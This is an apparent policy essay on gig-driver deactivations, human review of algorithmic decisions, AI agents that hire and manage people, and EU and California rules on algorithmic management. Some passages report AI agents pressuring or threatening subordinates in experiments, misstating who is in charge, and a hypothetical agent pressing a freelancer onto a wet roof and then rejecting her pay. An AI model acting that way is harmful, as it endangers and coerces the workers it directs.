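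In New York, the Taxi Workers Alliance collected 341 responses from deactivated drivers, and the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund analysed them. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) and *NYC App-Based Drivers* (Wishnia) report the results.

| Survey | Deactivated at least once | Told nothing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (Human Rights Watch) | 40 of 127 | A third of those deactivated got no explanation | Nearly half of those deactivated said the company cleared them |
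| California (Rideshare Drivers United) | 66% | 30% of those deactivated got no reason | About 10% of those deactivated won an appeal |
| New York (Wishnia) | Everyone, by design | 70% at Uber and 76% at Lyft got no prior notice | 5% of those who appealed to Uber and 2% at Lyft were back on the app |

None of these samples is random. Drivers who have lost an account have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about deactivation than those who haven't, as the California report acknowledges. The answers are also self-reported, and nobody checked them against company files. Human Rights Watch infers a high error rate from the Texas workers whom companies cleared, but these were "nearly half" of 40, which is fewer than 20 people.

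Uber says it permanently deactivated fewer than 2 per cent of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025. The 66 per cent figure from California includes temporary blocks and covers a driver's whole time on the apps, so both figures could be accurate. If a company permanently removed 2 per cent of its drivers every six months, a driver would have about a 17 per cent chance of removal over four and a half years, the average time the deactivated drivers had worked for Uber. Even Uber's figure therefore implies a substantial risk for someone who drives for a living.

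The risk may be higher for couriers. Brooklyn College's *"Deliveristas" Rally for Job Protection* reports Uber's testimony that it permanently deactivated 2 per cent of its New York delivery workers each month in 2025, mostly for fraud or theft. At that rate, Uber would deactivate more than a fifth of them in a year, though many of the deactivated accounts may be short-lived and fraudulent.

The surveys are more useful for showing what happens to people who lose an account. In California, 18 per cent of deactivated drivers said they had lost their car and 12 per cent their home. Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* surveyed 727 drivers across the United States who had been deactivated in the previous five years. Close to two-thirds had fallen behind on bills, according to Futurism. Even a short block can cause financial harm. A Texas courier for the delivery app Favor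 sent in photos and location data to prove that she had completed an order, and got her account back after a week, but by then she had fallen behind on her rent.

### From 2 per cent to 90 per cent

Reinstatement rates differ partly because they are shares of different groups. The 10 per cent reinstatement rate in California appears to be a share of all deactivated drivers, including those who never appealed. Among Uber drivers, another 9 per cent appealed and heard nothing, and 9 per cent got a reply but felt that nobody had seriously considered their case. If these three groups include everyone who appealed, more than a third of appeals succeeded. Forty per cent of deactivated Uber drivers said the company hadn't told them enough about how to appeal. Many drivers may therefore have lost their accounts without anyone reviewing the decision.

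In New York, the Independent Drivers Guild, which is partly funded by Uber and helps drivers appeal, dismissed the survey. It said it had got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in a year, or 90 per cent of the cases it opened. Uber could not confirm the number and said it might include old cases. The Guild also said companies often deactivate drivers "permanently" over a late vehicle inspection or missing paperwork, then restore the account once the driver fixes the problem. Drivers accused of anything related to safety can't use the Guild's process, according to Documented's *Uber-Backed Group Opposes Bill to Protect Drivers From Unfair Deactivations* (2025).

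The Guild's 90 per cent and the survey's 5 per cent could therefore both be accurate. A driver who needs to upload a new inspection certificate will probably get back on the app, but one whom a passenger has accused of harassment probably won't.

The agreement on Uber drivers' appeals in Washington State has a similar gap. It excludes deactivations for assault, harassment, discrimination, fraud or driving under the influence, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. If the company's own finding is enough to trigger the exclusion, a driver falsely accused of fraud cannot appeal under the agreement.

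The best records come from Seattle, where a city-funded centre run by the Drivers Union helped ride-hailing drivers challenge deactivations from July 2021 to January 2023. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) analyses about 1,400 verified cases instead of relying on drivers' memories. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that about 80 per cent of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back.

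This high success rate doesn't show that representation caused it. More than half the cases concerned minor matters, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy submitted instead of an original document. A common early problem was a background check that counted an accident against a driver who hadn't caused it, according to the Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report*. Some of these drivers might have succeeded alone. Lyft fairly objected that the study ignored the other ways drivers could ask for a review. Comparing represented drivers with similar drivers who appealed alone would better show whether representation helps.

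Drivers who won reinstatement had been suspended for a median of 111 days. A driver who had earned $700 a week would have lost about $11,000 in that time, minus anything earned on other apps. The centre opened with a backlog of older cases, which may have lengthened the median, but some later cases were slow too. Uber deactivated the driver Anwar Abdella in September 2022 after an incident with two passengers. He said they were drunk and attacked him, and that he drove away. The police dropped the case soon afterwards, but Uber did not restore his account until August 2023.

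The researchers also found that companies deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but that more of the drivers of colour got their accounts back. They concluded that companies were removing drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. If so, deactivation rates alone would not have shown the bias.

### How a small error rate removes many honest drivers

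Suppose a platform has 80,000 drivers, roughly the number of active ride-hailing drivers in New York, and 1 per cent of them are committing fraud. The platform's software catches 90 per cent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest drivers. The platform removes everyone it flags:

- 800 fraudulent drivers × 90% = 720 correctly removed
- 79,200 honest drivers × 1% = 792 wrongly removed

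The software correctly clears 99 per cent of honest drivers, yet more than half of the 1,512 people it removes are honest, because honest drivers far outnumber fraudulent ones. If fraud were more common, a larger share of the removals would be correct, but the number of honest drivers removed would hardly change.

An appeal helps only the people who make one. Suppose 40 per cent of the honest drivers appeal, and reviewers recognise the mistake in 80 per cent of those cases. The reviewers restore 253 accounts, and 539 honest drivers remain deactivated. The table shows how that last number would change if the platform altered one part of the process at a time.

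| Process | Honest drivers who stay off the app |
|---|---|
| 40% appeal, and reviewers catch 80% of mistakes | 539 |
| 40% appeal, and reviewers catch every mistake | 475 |
| 80% appeal, and reviewers catch 80% | 285 |
| Software wrongly flags 0.5% instead of 1%, with 40% appealing and reviewers catching 80% | 269 |
| A person checks every flag before removal and catches 80% | 158 |

Perfect reviewers would make little difference if most drivers never appealed. Telling drivers how to appeal, or giving them someone to appeal for them, would help more. Checking every flag before deactivating an account would help most, and would spare drivers the weeks without income. The benefit of checking every flag assumes that reviewers would be as careful with 1,512 flags as with a few hundred appeals.

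A reinstatement rate can easily mislead. In the same example, if 20 per cent of the fraudulent drivers also appealed and all of them lost, the platform could truthfully report that 55 per cent of appeals succeeded, even though only 17 per cent of all the removed drivers and 32 per cent of the honest ones would be back. Chicago's figure of under 4 per cent is a share of all removals, while the Guild's 90 per cent is a share of cases opened, so the two can't be compared directly.

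These numbers are for a single check. If the software ran every month and its mistakes were independent, an honest driver would have about an 11 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in a year. In practice the software might keep flagging the same people, such as drivers who share a car with a relative, which would spare most drivers but be much worse for a few.

### What happens when people oversee a biased program

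The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a program that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train programs that predicted who would perform well. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality.

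In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. The researchers randomly assigned them the generic program, the fair program or no program. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well. The researchers told those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

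The warning didn't help much. Professionals were just as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one. Without a program, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic program it turned into a preference for men. The generic program also made them discriminate against Italians.

But the professionals often went against the program's recommendations. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the program. The program's weak influence was still enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias.

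A regulator judging a platform's human reviewers would need to know how often they were right, not just how often they rejected the software's recommendations. Reviewers who reject a third of the recommendations could be rejecting the wrong third, and the software could still be biasing their other decisions.

The experiment differs from an appeal because the professionals were choosing between strangers for small sums, and no applicant could reply to a bad grade. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the program. A reviewer at a platform might feel the same pressure if the company mostly worries about fraud.

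Explaining the software to reviewers may not be enough either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Little research yet directly compares people, software and the two together. Kaya and Bogers (2026) describe such evaluations of fairness in hiring as scarce, and hiring has received far more attention than deactivation.

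### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't. The policies give governments an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms, because a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that person.

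Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

He was writing about governments, but platforms also use human involvement as a defence. Uber told Minnesota officials in 2023 that it bans no driver over a safety report without human review (Uber presentation, 2023). The Root reported that Uber gave a similar answer to the California survey. *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) describes a Chicago driver who lost money after her temporary licence was mistakenly marked as fraudulent. Uber responded that the error was not "AI", which may be true but doesn't make the decision any more accurate.

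One reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine cites drivers who take over from an autonomous car in danger and child welfare workers who correct bad algorithmic advice. It concludes that companies should have to test their oversight, which is close to Green's demand for evidence. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues that some decisions, such as those on ambiguous loan applications, need human judgement. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy, which matter to a worker even if a human reviewer is no more accurate than the software.

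Unlike a routine check of a fraud flag, an appeal also lets the driver add new evidence, such as dashcam footage. Green's argument doesn't fully address this advantage, so it is stronger against routine approval of the software's decisions than against an appeal in which someone considers the new evidence.

### What might make a review work

Drivers in the California survey often said that companies ignored their evidence. One offered to upload dashcam video of all five of his rides from the night of a complaint, but Lyft said he didn't need to. A driver named James Jordan lost his Uber account after refusing more rides that led him away from home at the end of a ten-hour shift. He says that nobody took up his offer of footage and that he learned the stated reason, old passenger complaints, only when he went to small claims court.

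Reviewers need time to consider such evidence. In comments to the Financial Times, quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, Green says that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases. A reviewer with ten minutes per case can't watch a recording of a 25-minute ride, let alone compare it with the complaint. Platforms could spend a few minutes on simple document problems and much more time on disputed accusations.

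Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. Human Rights Watch reports that workers generally have to appeal through the app or by email to call centre staff who have little power to overturn a decision. In Australia, Uber didn't let Umair Ayyub's reviewers consider his explanations, so more time wouldn't have helped them.

It might help if reviewers read the driver's account and formed their own view before seeing the software's score. In the European experiment, the program's grades appeared beside each applicant's details, and the researchers didn't test another order. Reading the driver's account first would at least be possible at Uber in New York, where since June 2025 the company has told drivers when it receives a complaint and given them a short description and a form for their side of the story. An early response is more useful than an appeal months later, when the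 driver may have forgotten the trip.

Lyft has a different member of its safety team review each appeal. This is better than asking the original reviewer to admit a mistake, but both reviewers work for the same company and may share its assumptions about which drivers are suspicious. An outside decision-maker would be more independent but would still need the company's trip data.

There isn't enough evidence to say which of these changes would help most, but a platform could find out. It could take 100 old cases in which the truth later became clear, 50 involving honest drivers and 50 involving dangerous or fraudulent ones, and mix them into its reviewers' normal work. It could vary whether reviewers saw the score or the driver's explanation first, and how much time they had for each case. If reviewers cleared only 15 of the 50 honest drivers, the platform would know that its review didn't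 work, however many reviewers it employed. The same test would show how many of the other 50 drivers they wrongly reinstated.

Seattle may eventually provide better data on real appeals. Its current deactivation law for couriers and other app workers requires companies to report deactivations, reinstatements and statistics on workers' challenges, according to a guide by the Seattle Office of Labor Standards. Those reports should cover workers who never answer a survey or contact a union, but they won't show how many of the workers who remained deactivated had done nothing wrong.

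## AI agents that hire and direct people

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can carry out a series of steps by itself, such as finding a worker, writing to her and paying her. A few agents now do this, though publicity makes it look more common than it is. Uber's drivers knew which company had closed their accounts, even when they didn't know why, but someone who takes a job from an AI agent may not know who operates it.

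### RentAHuman

At the start of February 2026, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. Becher (2026) describes the process in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. A developer connects an agent to the site. The agent searches profiles by location and hourly rate, then either messages someone or posts a "bounty", a task with a set price that people can apply to do. The site holds the money in escrow while the worker does the job. The worker then sends proof, typically a photo with a time or location stamp, and the agent triggers the payment if it accepts the proof.

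On 3 December 2026, RentAHuman's home page advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no number of completed tasks. In March, when the site had about 590,000 registered workers, Tani put the number of completed jobs at more than 5,500. Even if a different worker did each job, fewer than one in 100 registered workers had completed one.

The site's count of available work is also misleading. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every public bounty on 20 February and got 303, while the home page advertised 12,049. The 303 bounties offered exactly 12,049 places in total, because a single listing can ask for hundreds of people to follow a social media account. Requesters had marked 37 bounties as completed, but 35 showed no place filled. A requester can close a listing by hand, so "completed" doesn't prove that anyone did the work or got paid.

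Early users found little work. A reporter earned nothing in two days, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Landes's *Rent-a-Human* mentions a $40 job collecting a parcel in San Francisco that attracted 30 applicants but was still not done two days later. The German newspaper *Die Zeit* found no completed jobs, according to a blog post by the software vendor Artificial Studio (2026). That is no longer true and may not have been true even then. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes one person who earned €9 by walking in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and another who earned $70 by holding a sign in Budapest for two hours.

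The sign read "An AI hired me for this job", but Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist, had placed the order to try out the site. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from 31 May. The site labelled 676 as coming from humans and 72 from agents or bots, and those 72 came from only 20 account names.

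These labels aren't reliable either. In February, 99 of the 303 bounties Mehta and Deshkumar studied had arrived through channels meant for software, yet all 99 were labeled "human". People can use those channels too, so a worker reading a listing can't tell whether an agent posted it on its own initiative, and nobody outside the company knows how many agents did.

The company has also mentioned an "AI-managed laundromat" among its experiments in *RentAHuman*, a profile on the site of its investor, Y Combinator. The profile doesn't say where the laundromat is, whether anyone works there or how it has performed, and there seems to be no independent account of it.

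### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs, an AI research startup, provides better evidence. In April 2026 it gave an agent named Luna a credit card, internet access and a budget of $100,000, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and hire staff, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna had job advertisements online within five minutes. Some candidates it interviewed didn't realise they were talking to an AI, according to Andon's launch post, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

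Luna also hired painters, gave them instructions by phone, paid them when they had finished and left a review. It changed employees' schedules without a human approving the changes first, according to *On Running a Real Business*, a post by Luna on the shop's site. But Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

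In August Andon announced that Luna had fired an employee, which Andon believed was a first for an AI boss. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook that set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but then lost it from memory and kept forgiving the lateness. Andon's staff told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that they also told Luna about earlier warnings, and that Luna recommended another formal warning but agreed to dismissal after further prompting. Luna then left the conversation with the employee to a human, according to Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026).

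It is hard to call the San Francisco dismissal the AI's decision, because people raised the problem and pressed for an answer until the software approved. In Kraków, by contrast, Uber's reviewers seemed to approve whatever the software had flagged. The San Francisco dismissal may have been fair, since few managers would tolerate 17 late arrivals, and the dismissal didn't trouble a co-worker who told Pirate Wires that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" as a boss. But a less open company could get the answer it wanted from an agent in the same way and present it as impartial. To contest such a dismissal, an employee would need to see the prompts as well as the agent's reasons.

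Luna was also unreliable about who was in charge. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, it said that if the staff formed a union, they would bargain with Luna itself as "the owner and operator". A union would have to bargain with Andon Labs, which, according to Luna in the same interview, owned the shop and had to approve major decisions.

Andon also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent named Mona oversees hiring and stock while human baristas serve customers (Brooks, 2026, *The barista is human*). Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop*. Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said at a business conference that the café had passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities (Lichtenberg).

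The café provides the only published example from these trials of workers objecting to an instruction on safety grounds. Mona had ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account that Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven but dropped the idea when the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. This was an easy case, because the danger was obvious, the staff had guaranteed pay and nothing depended on the eggs.

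These trials are the closest documented examples of AI agents acting as line managers of real employees, but they don't show how an ordinary company would use one. Such a company might watch its agent less closely than Andon does, and would have less reason to publish its mistakes.

### How agents differ from older platform software

A delivery app usually sends every courier the same kinds of message, such as a route, a deadline or a warning. An agent writes its instructions in conversation and can change them during the task, which can help the worker. The courier who sheltered from the storm got an automatic reply, while Mona dropped its idea about the oven when the staff explained the problem.

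An AI agent can also argue with a worker who refuses a task. It can offer more money, say that other workers have managed the job or keep asking until the worker gives in. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes experiments in which AI models directed another AI through office tasks such as tidying a data file. In the default setup, the four models not made by Anthropic reported escalating to criticism of the other AI's competence and threats to its existence. The experiments suggest that a manager built on a language model can resort to pressure even when nobody has designed a rule that penalises refusal. No people took part, so the experiments don't show that agents would threaten human workers.

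The agent may also judge the finished work. On RentAHuman, the customer's agent can change the requirements and decide whether the worker has met them, and her pay depends on that decision. YeckehZaare found requests for photos as proof in 37.1 per cent of listings and for proof of identity in 30.9 per cent, so a worker may have to identify herself to a customer who stays anonymous.

### A freelancer and a wet roof

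Suppose Elena, a self-employed photographer in Turin, uses a marketplace like RentAHuman that also rates its workers. An agent offers her €80 to photograph storm damage to the roof of a three-storey house. She takes 12 pictures from the street and from a neighbour's balcony. The agent replies that the pictures don't show the back of the chimney, and tells her to climb out of the attic window. The tiles are wet and she has no harness, so she refuses. She refuses again when the agent offers another €20 and says that other photographers have done it.

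The agent then rejects Elena's pictures, the €80 goes back to whoever runs the agent, and she gets one star. Her nine earlier jobs all earned five stars, so her average falls from 5 to 4.6.

Elena is probably self-employed. The agent can't be her employer because it isn't a legal person. Her employer could in principle be the operator, meaning the person or company that runs the agent, or the marketplace. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment. That is a good argument for someone who takes orders from the same operator every day, but it is weaker for a single afternoon's work, since a homeowner can also give a roofer very exact instructions without becoming his employer.

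If the marketplace counts as a digital labour platform, she may still have rights under the EU Platform Work Directive, which Italy transposed on time. The marketplace holds the money and keeps the ratings, which looks a lot like organising the work, though it would say that it only advertises tasks and that the agent belongs to a customer. The definition also requires the service to involve automated systems, and a rating that determines who gets offers would probably be enough.

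If the directive applies, Elena can ask for an explanation and a review of the refusal to pay. The marketplace might reply that it refused nothing, because its terms leave approval to the customer. She could answer that the marketplace itself returned the escrow money. Her right to a review might also depend on who the operator is, which she doesn't know. The directive's review procedure excludes some self-employed people who sell to consumers through an intermediary, so she might have the right if the operator is an insurance company but not if it is the homeowner.

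The presumption of employment wouldn't help her much, because it depends on control by the platform, and here the operator's agent gave the orders. The directive's safety rules cover only employees.

Convention 193 comes closer to her problem, because its right to leave danger extends to the self-employed. Elena would have to argue that this right covers someone who never got onto the roof. She would also have to inform the platform without delay, and telling the customer's agent might not count, so she should message the marketplace too. But the treaty isn't in force. Even if it were, its right to a review covers money the platform owes, and the marketplace would say that any debt is the operator's.

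Data protection law applies more directly to the operator. If the agent rejected Elena's pictures without any person looking at them, she can argue that this was a solely automated decision with a legal effect, like the deductions that Ola's software made from drivers' earnings. She could then demand that a person reconsider it. But the GDPR doesn't cover purely household activities, so it might not apply to a homeowner who uses an agent. It also may not apply to an operator outside the EU.

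She has a separate argument against the marketplace about her 4.6 score. The marketplace calculates the score and other operators' agents use it to choose workers, so she can cite *SCHUFA* to argue that the score is itself an automated decision. She would need evidence that agents rely heavily on it and that one bad rating reduces the work she gets.

First Elena has to find the operator, which received her data from the marketplace. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21) that people can normally ask who specifically has received their data, not just what kind of recipient. Asking the marketplace could therefore get her the operator's name, though it may take a month, or much longer if the marketplace refuses.

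Contract law may be her best route to the €80. The listing asked for photographs of storm damage, and one party can't normally add a requirement to climb onto the roof after the other has accepted. If her 12 pictures showed the damage, she did what she had agreed to do. If the damage was behind the chimney and the listing said so, she didn't finish the job, and her claim is weaker even though she was right not to climb. She should keep the listing and the messages as evidence. Few people would hire a lawyer over €80, though, and a court can't easily repair her rating.

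### The same roof with an AI manager

Now suppose Elena works for a surveying firm in Turin that uses an AI agent to assign jobs and supervise its staff. The agent sends the same messages, and she refuses in the same way. The agent then marks the visit as failed and lowers her performance score.

The firm clearly employs Elena. It chose to manage her through software, so the agent's instruction is the firm's, just as a foreman's would be. EU law requires employers to protect staff who work at height from falls, and an order to climb onto wet tiles without a harness breaks that rule. Italy's highest court has held that employees may refuse work, and still be paid, while their employer neglects its safety duties. Elena doesn't have to show that she had already entered the danger, which a law that protects only people who leave danger might require.

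If the firm later denies Elena a bonus because of her score, she can argue that it is penalising her for a justified refusal. The firm may answer that the agent scored a failed visit without considering why it had failed. Deliveroo made much the same argument about absences in Bologna and lost, although that case was decided under discrimination law. Elena also has better evidence than most employees who refuse a foreman's order, because the agent put the order in writing. She can ask for the messages under the GDPR if the firm has kept them. An agent that gives instructions by phone, as Luna did with the painters, might leave no such record.

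As an employee, Elena has more protection than a freelancer when she refuses an instruction, but she may have fewer rights and a less clear procedure for disputing the software's decisions afterwards. A surveying firm that manages its own staff isn't a digital labour platform, so the Platform Work Directive doesn't guarantee her a human decision before the firm dismisses her, or a reply within two weeks. She has to rely on Italian dismissal law and, if the agent alone makes a significant decision about her, on the GDPR.

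If the agent were her only manager, she would also have to work out whom to tell. The European rule for workers who can't reach a superior might not help her, because an agent that answers within seconds might look like a superior who is easy to reach. But the agent is of little use in an emergency unless it can cancel the job or call someone who can.

### Who answers for the agent?

A lawyer writing in JURIST argues that the law isn't ready for AI agents to hire people, because no legal system recognises an agent as a person. An agent can't intend to be bound by a contract, and a worker who doesn't get paid can't sue it. The worker's contract must therefore be with the agent's developer, the account owner or the marketplace, and RentAHuman's language about agents that "hire" people doesn't make clear which.

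The opposing view is that existing law already applies to the operator, because an agent is a tool and a person who uses a tool to make contracts is bound by them. A model law adopted by the UN's trade law commission in 2024 takes this approach, attributing an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. In a Canadian case the same year, a chatbot on Air Canada's website had misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement fares, and the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

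For contracts, the second view is more convincing. If the agent can't be a party, that is a reason to look for the person who connected it to the marketplace and funded the payment, not to conclude that nobody hired Elena. This can be simple when a company accepts the role of employer, as Andon Labs did. It is harder when an operator doesn't know that its agent is hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar found an account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, that had posted parts of its work as bounties, though they couldn't rule out a human behind it. Such an operator might say that it never authorised the agent to hire people. A worker could reply that she couldn't have known this, and that the operator had given the agent access to a marketplace and money to spend there.

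The gap is more serious where liability depends on what someone knew or should have foreseen. The JURIST commentary points out that an agent with a broad goal can produce an unlawful instruction that its operator never wrote or read. If Elena had climbed onto the roof and fallen, not having seen the instruction probably wouldn't excuse the operator from a negligence claim. Someone who tells an agent to get pictures of every part of a roof can foresee that it may send a person up there. An operator who asked only for an estimate of repair costs would be harder to blame if the agent then hired a photographer on its own.

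Criminal law is harder to apply, because it often requires intent or knowledge. The same author gives the example of an agent that has to find out everything about someone's daily routine. It hires one person to note when the target leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to check which car is parked outside a house at night. A prosecutor could pursue an operator who asked for this, if she could find him. None of the three workers would know they were helping a stalker, so even a full right to refuse tasks wouldn't help them stop the stalking.

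## Proposals to extend these rights to every workplace

The Platform Work Directive, which guarantees a human decision on dismissal, does not cover most employees. The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) calls for a law to protect them. It cites a 2024 survey in which 27.4 per cent of workers in the EU got their tasks through a computer system and 26.5 per cent had a computer program monitoring their performance.

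Estimates of how many companies manage people this way range from a quarter to 80 per cent, partly because researchers count different things. Wolters Kluwer cites an OECD survey in which 79 per cent of managers in the European countries studied worked for firms that used at least one such tool, a threshold that a single scheduling program might meet.

### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to some of this software in any industry. It classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to hire, promote or dismiss people, to monitor and evaluate their performance, or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. A program that gives the best repair jobs to the fastest engineers is therefore high-risk, but one that sends the nearest engineer may not be. Software that only follows fixed rules written by people may not count as AI. Such software could probably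 apply Amazon's old rule of a written warning for 30 minutes off task.

Under Article 14, the company that makes a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The employer must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Article 26(7) requires the employer to tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system. Under Article 86, a worker can ask for an explanation of a decision based on the system's output if it significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

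The Act gives workers no general right to have a decision reviewed, and no right to refuse an instruction. Whoever supervises the system has the power to override it, so a picker who gets an absurd instruction can't override it herself. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, points out that employers have fewer duties under the Act than the companies that supply the software. National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce most of these duties.

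Workers can't rely on most of this yet. The rules for high-risk workplace systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably be of little use before then either. Until then, employees can rely on the AI Act's ban on software that infers their emotions at work, in force since February 2025, and on the GDPR and the ordinary law on dismissal, safety and consultation.

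### The European Parliament's request

The European Parliament can't propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the Commission to. It did so on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. The wording is a compromise. *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that members removed a call for a "legislative initiative" after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party. The text still asks for "a proposal", which left it unclear whether the rules had to be binding.

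The European Parliament wants the rules to cover every worker and employer in the EU, and takes its definition of algorithmic management from the Platform Work Directive. A person would always have to decide on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, discipline and "any changes in remuneration". Taken literally, the last item would require someone to approve every weekly bonus that software calculates from output. A law would need to specify whether a person must approve each bonus or only the formula used to calculate it.

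Workers could ask for an explanation of a wider range of decisions, including how software allocates their tasks, sets their hours and scores their performance. They could ask for a review if they thought a decision had infringed their rights, but this review has the same weakness as the directive's. A worker whose score was too low because of a faulty scanner would first have to find a right that the score infringes.

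The request would let workers or their representatives ask the employer to review the whole system if they had a justified concern that it threatened health or safety, and it would protect them from adverse treatment for asking. It would give them no right to refuse an instruction. The picker whose target rose from 175 items an hour to 200 could challenge the target, but she would have to keep up with it while her employer considered her challenge.

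Labour inspectorates would monitor the software's effects on health and fundamental rights, and could demand information about the software. Data protection authorities would supervise the use of workers' data. This division makes sense because inspectors are better placed than data regulators to judge whether a target makes people work too fast.

### The Commission's Quality Jobs Act

On 10 March 2026, the Commission repeated in its reply a general commitment to answer such requests "with a legislative act", depending on the outcome of consultations with employers and unions. But it also stressed enforcing the existing rules and, where necessary, adding "targeted complementary measures". Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) quotes a parliamentary source who called this "real doublespeak".

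The European Commission plans to address the subject in a wider Quality Jobs Act. Its second round of consultation, from 20 July to 28 September, covered five areas, including more transparent automated decisions, limits on excessive monitoring, protection from extreme heat and stronger labour inspections (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the Commission hadn't confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several instruments.

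*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 30 November 2026) says that Commission Executive Vice-President Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. The Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. At that pace, employees would get their new rights around the end of 2031.

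### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 7) in September 2025. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and required them to tell employees and job applicants about the systems they used.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act on 13 October. He said the bill imposed "overly broad restrictions" and failed to address misuse directly, according to Ogletree Deakins. He also objected that employers would have had to disclose even "the most innocuous tools", such as basic scheduling software, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes “No Robo Bosses Act”* (2025). He thought forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency already covered part of the problem (Mintz, *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act*, 2025).

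State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, later introduced a narrower bill, SB 947. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring or ordinary scheduling. It doesn't define discipline, so if software moves an employee to worse shifts, the employee may have to argue that the move was a punishment.

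An employer still can't rely solely on software for these decisions. If it relies primarily on software, a person must corroborate the result. The employer may not use a result that this person can't corroborate or finds misleading. If it uses the result, it must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software, that a person checked the result, and whom she can contact. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the software used.

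The corroboration may be weak, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the result. A manager could confirm from the scanner records that a picker had been idle for 40 minutes without asking her why. The act also gives her no right to have the decision reviewed afterwards. Because most Californian employees work at will, an employer that can't use the software's result can usually dismiss her without giving a reason.

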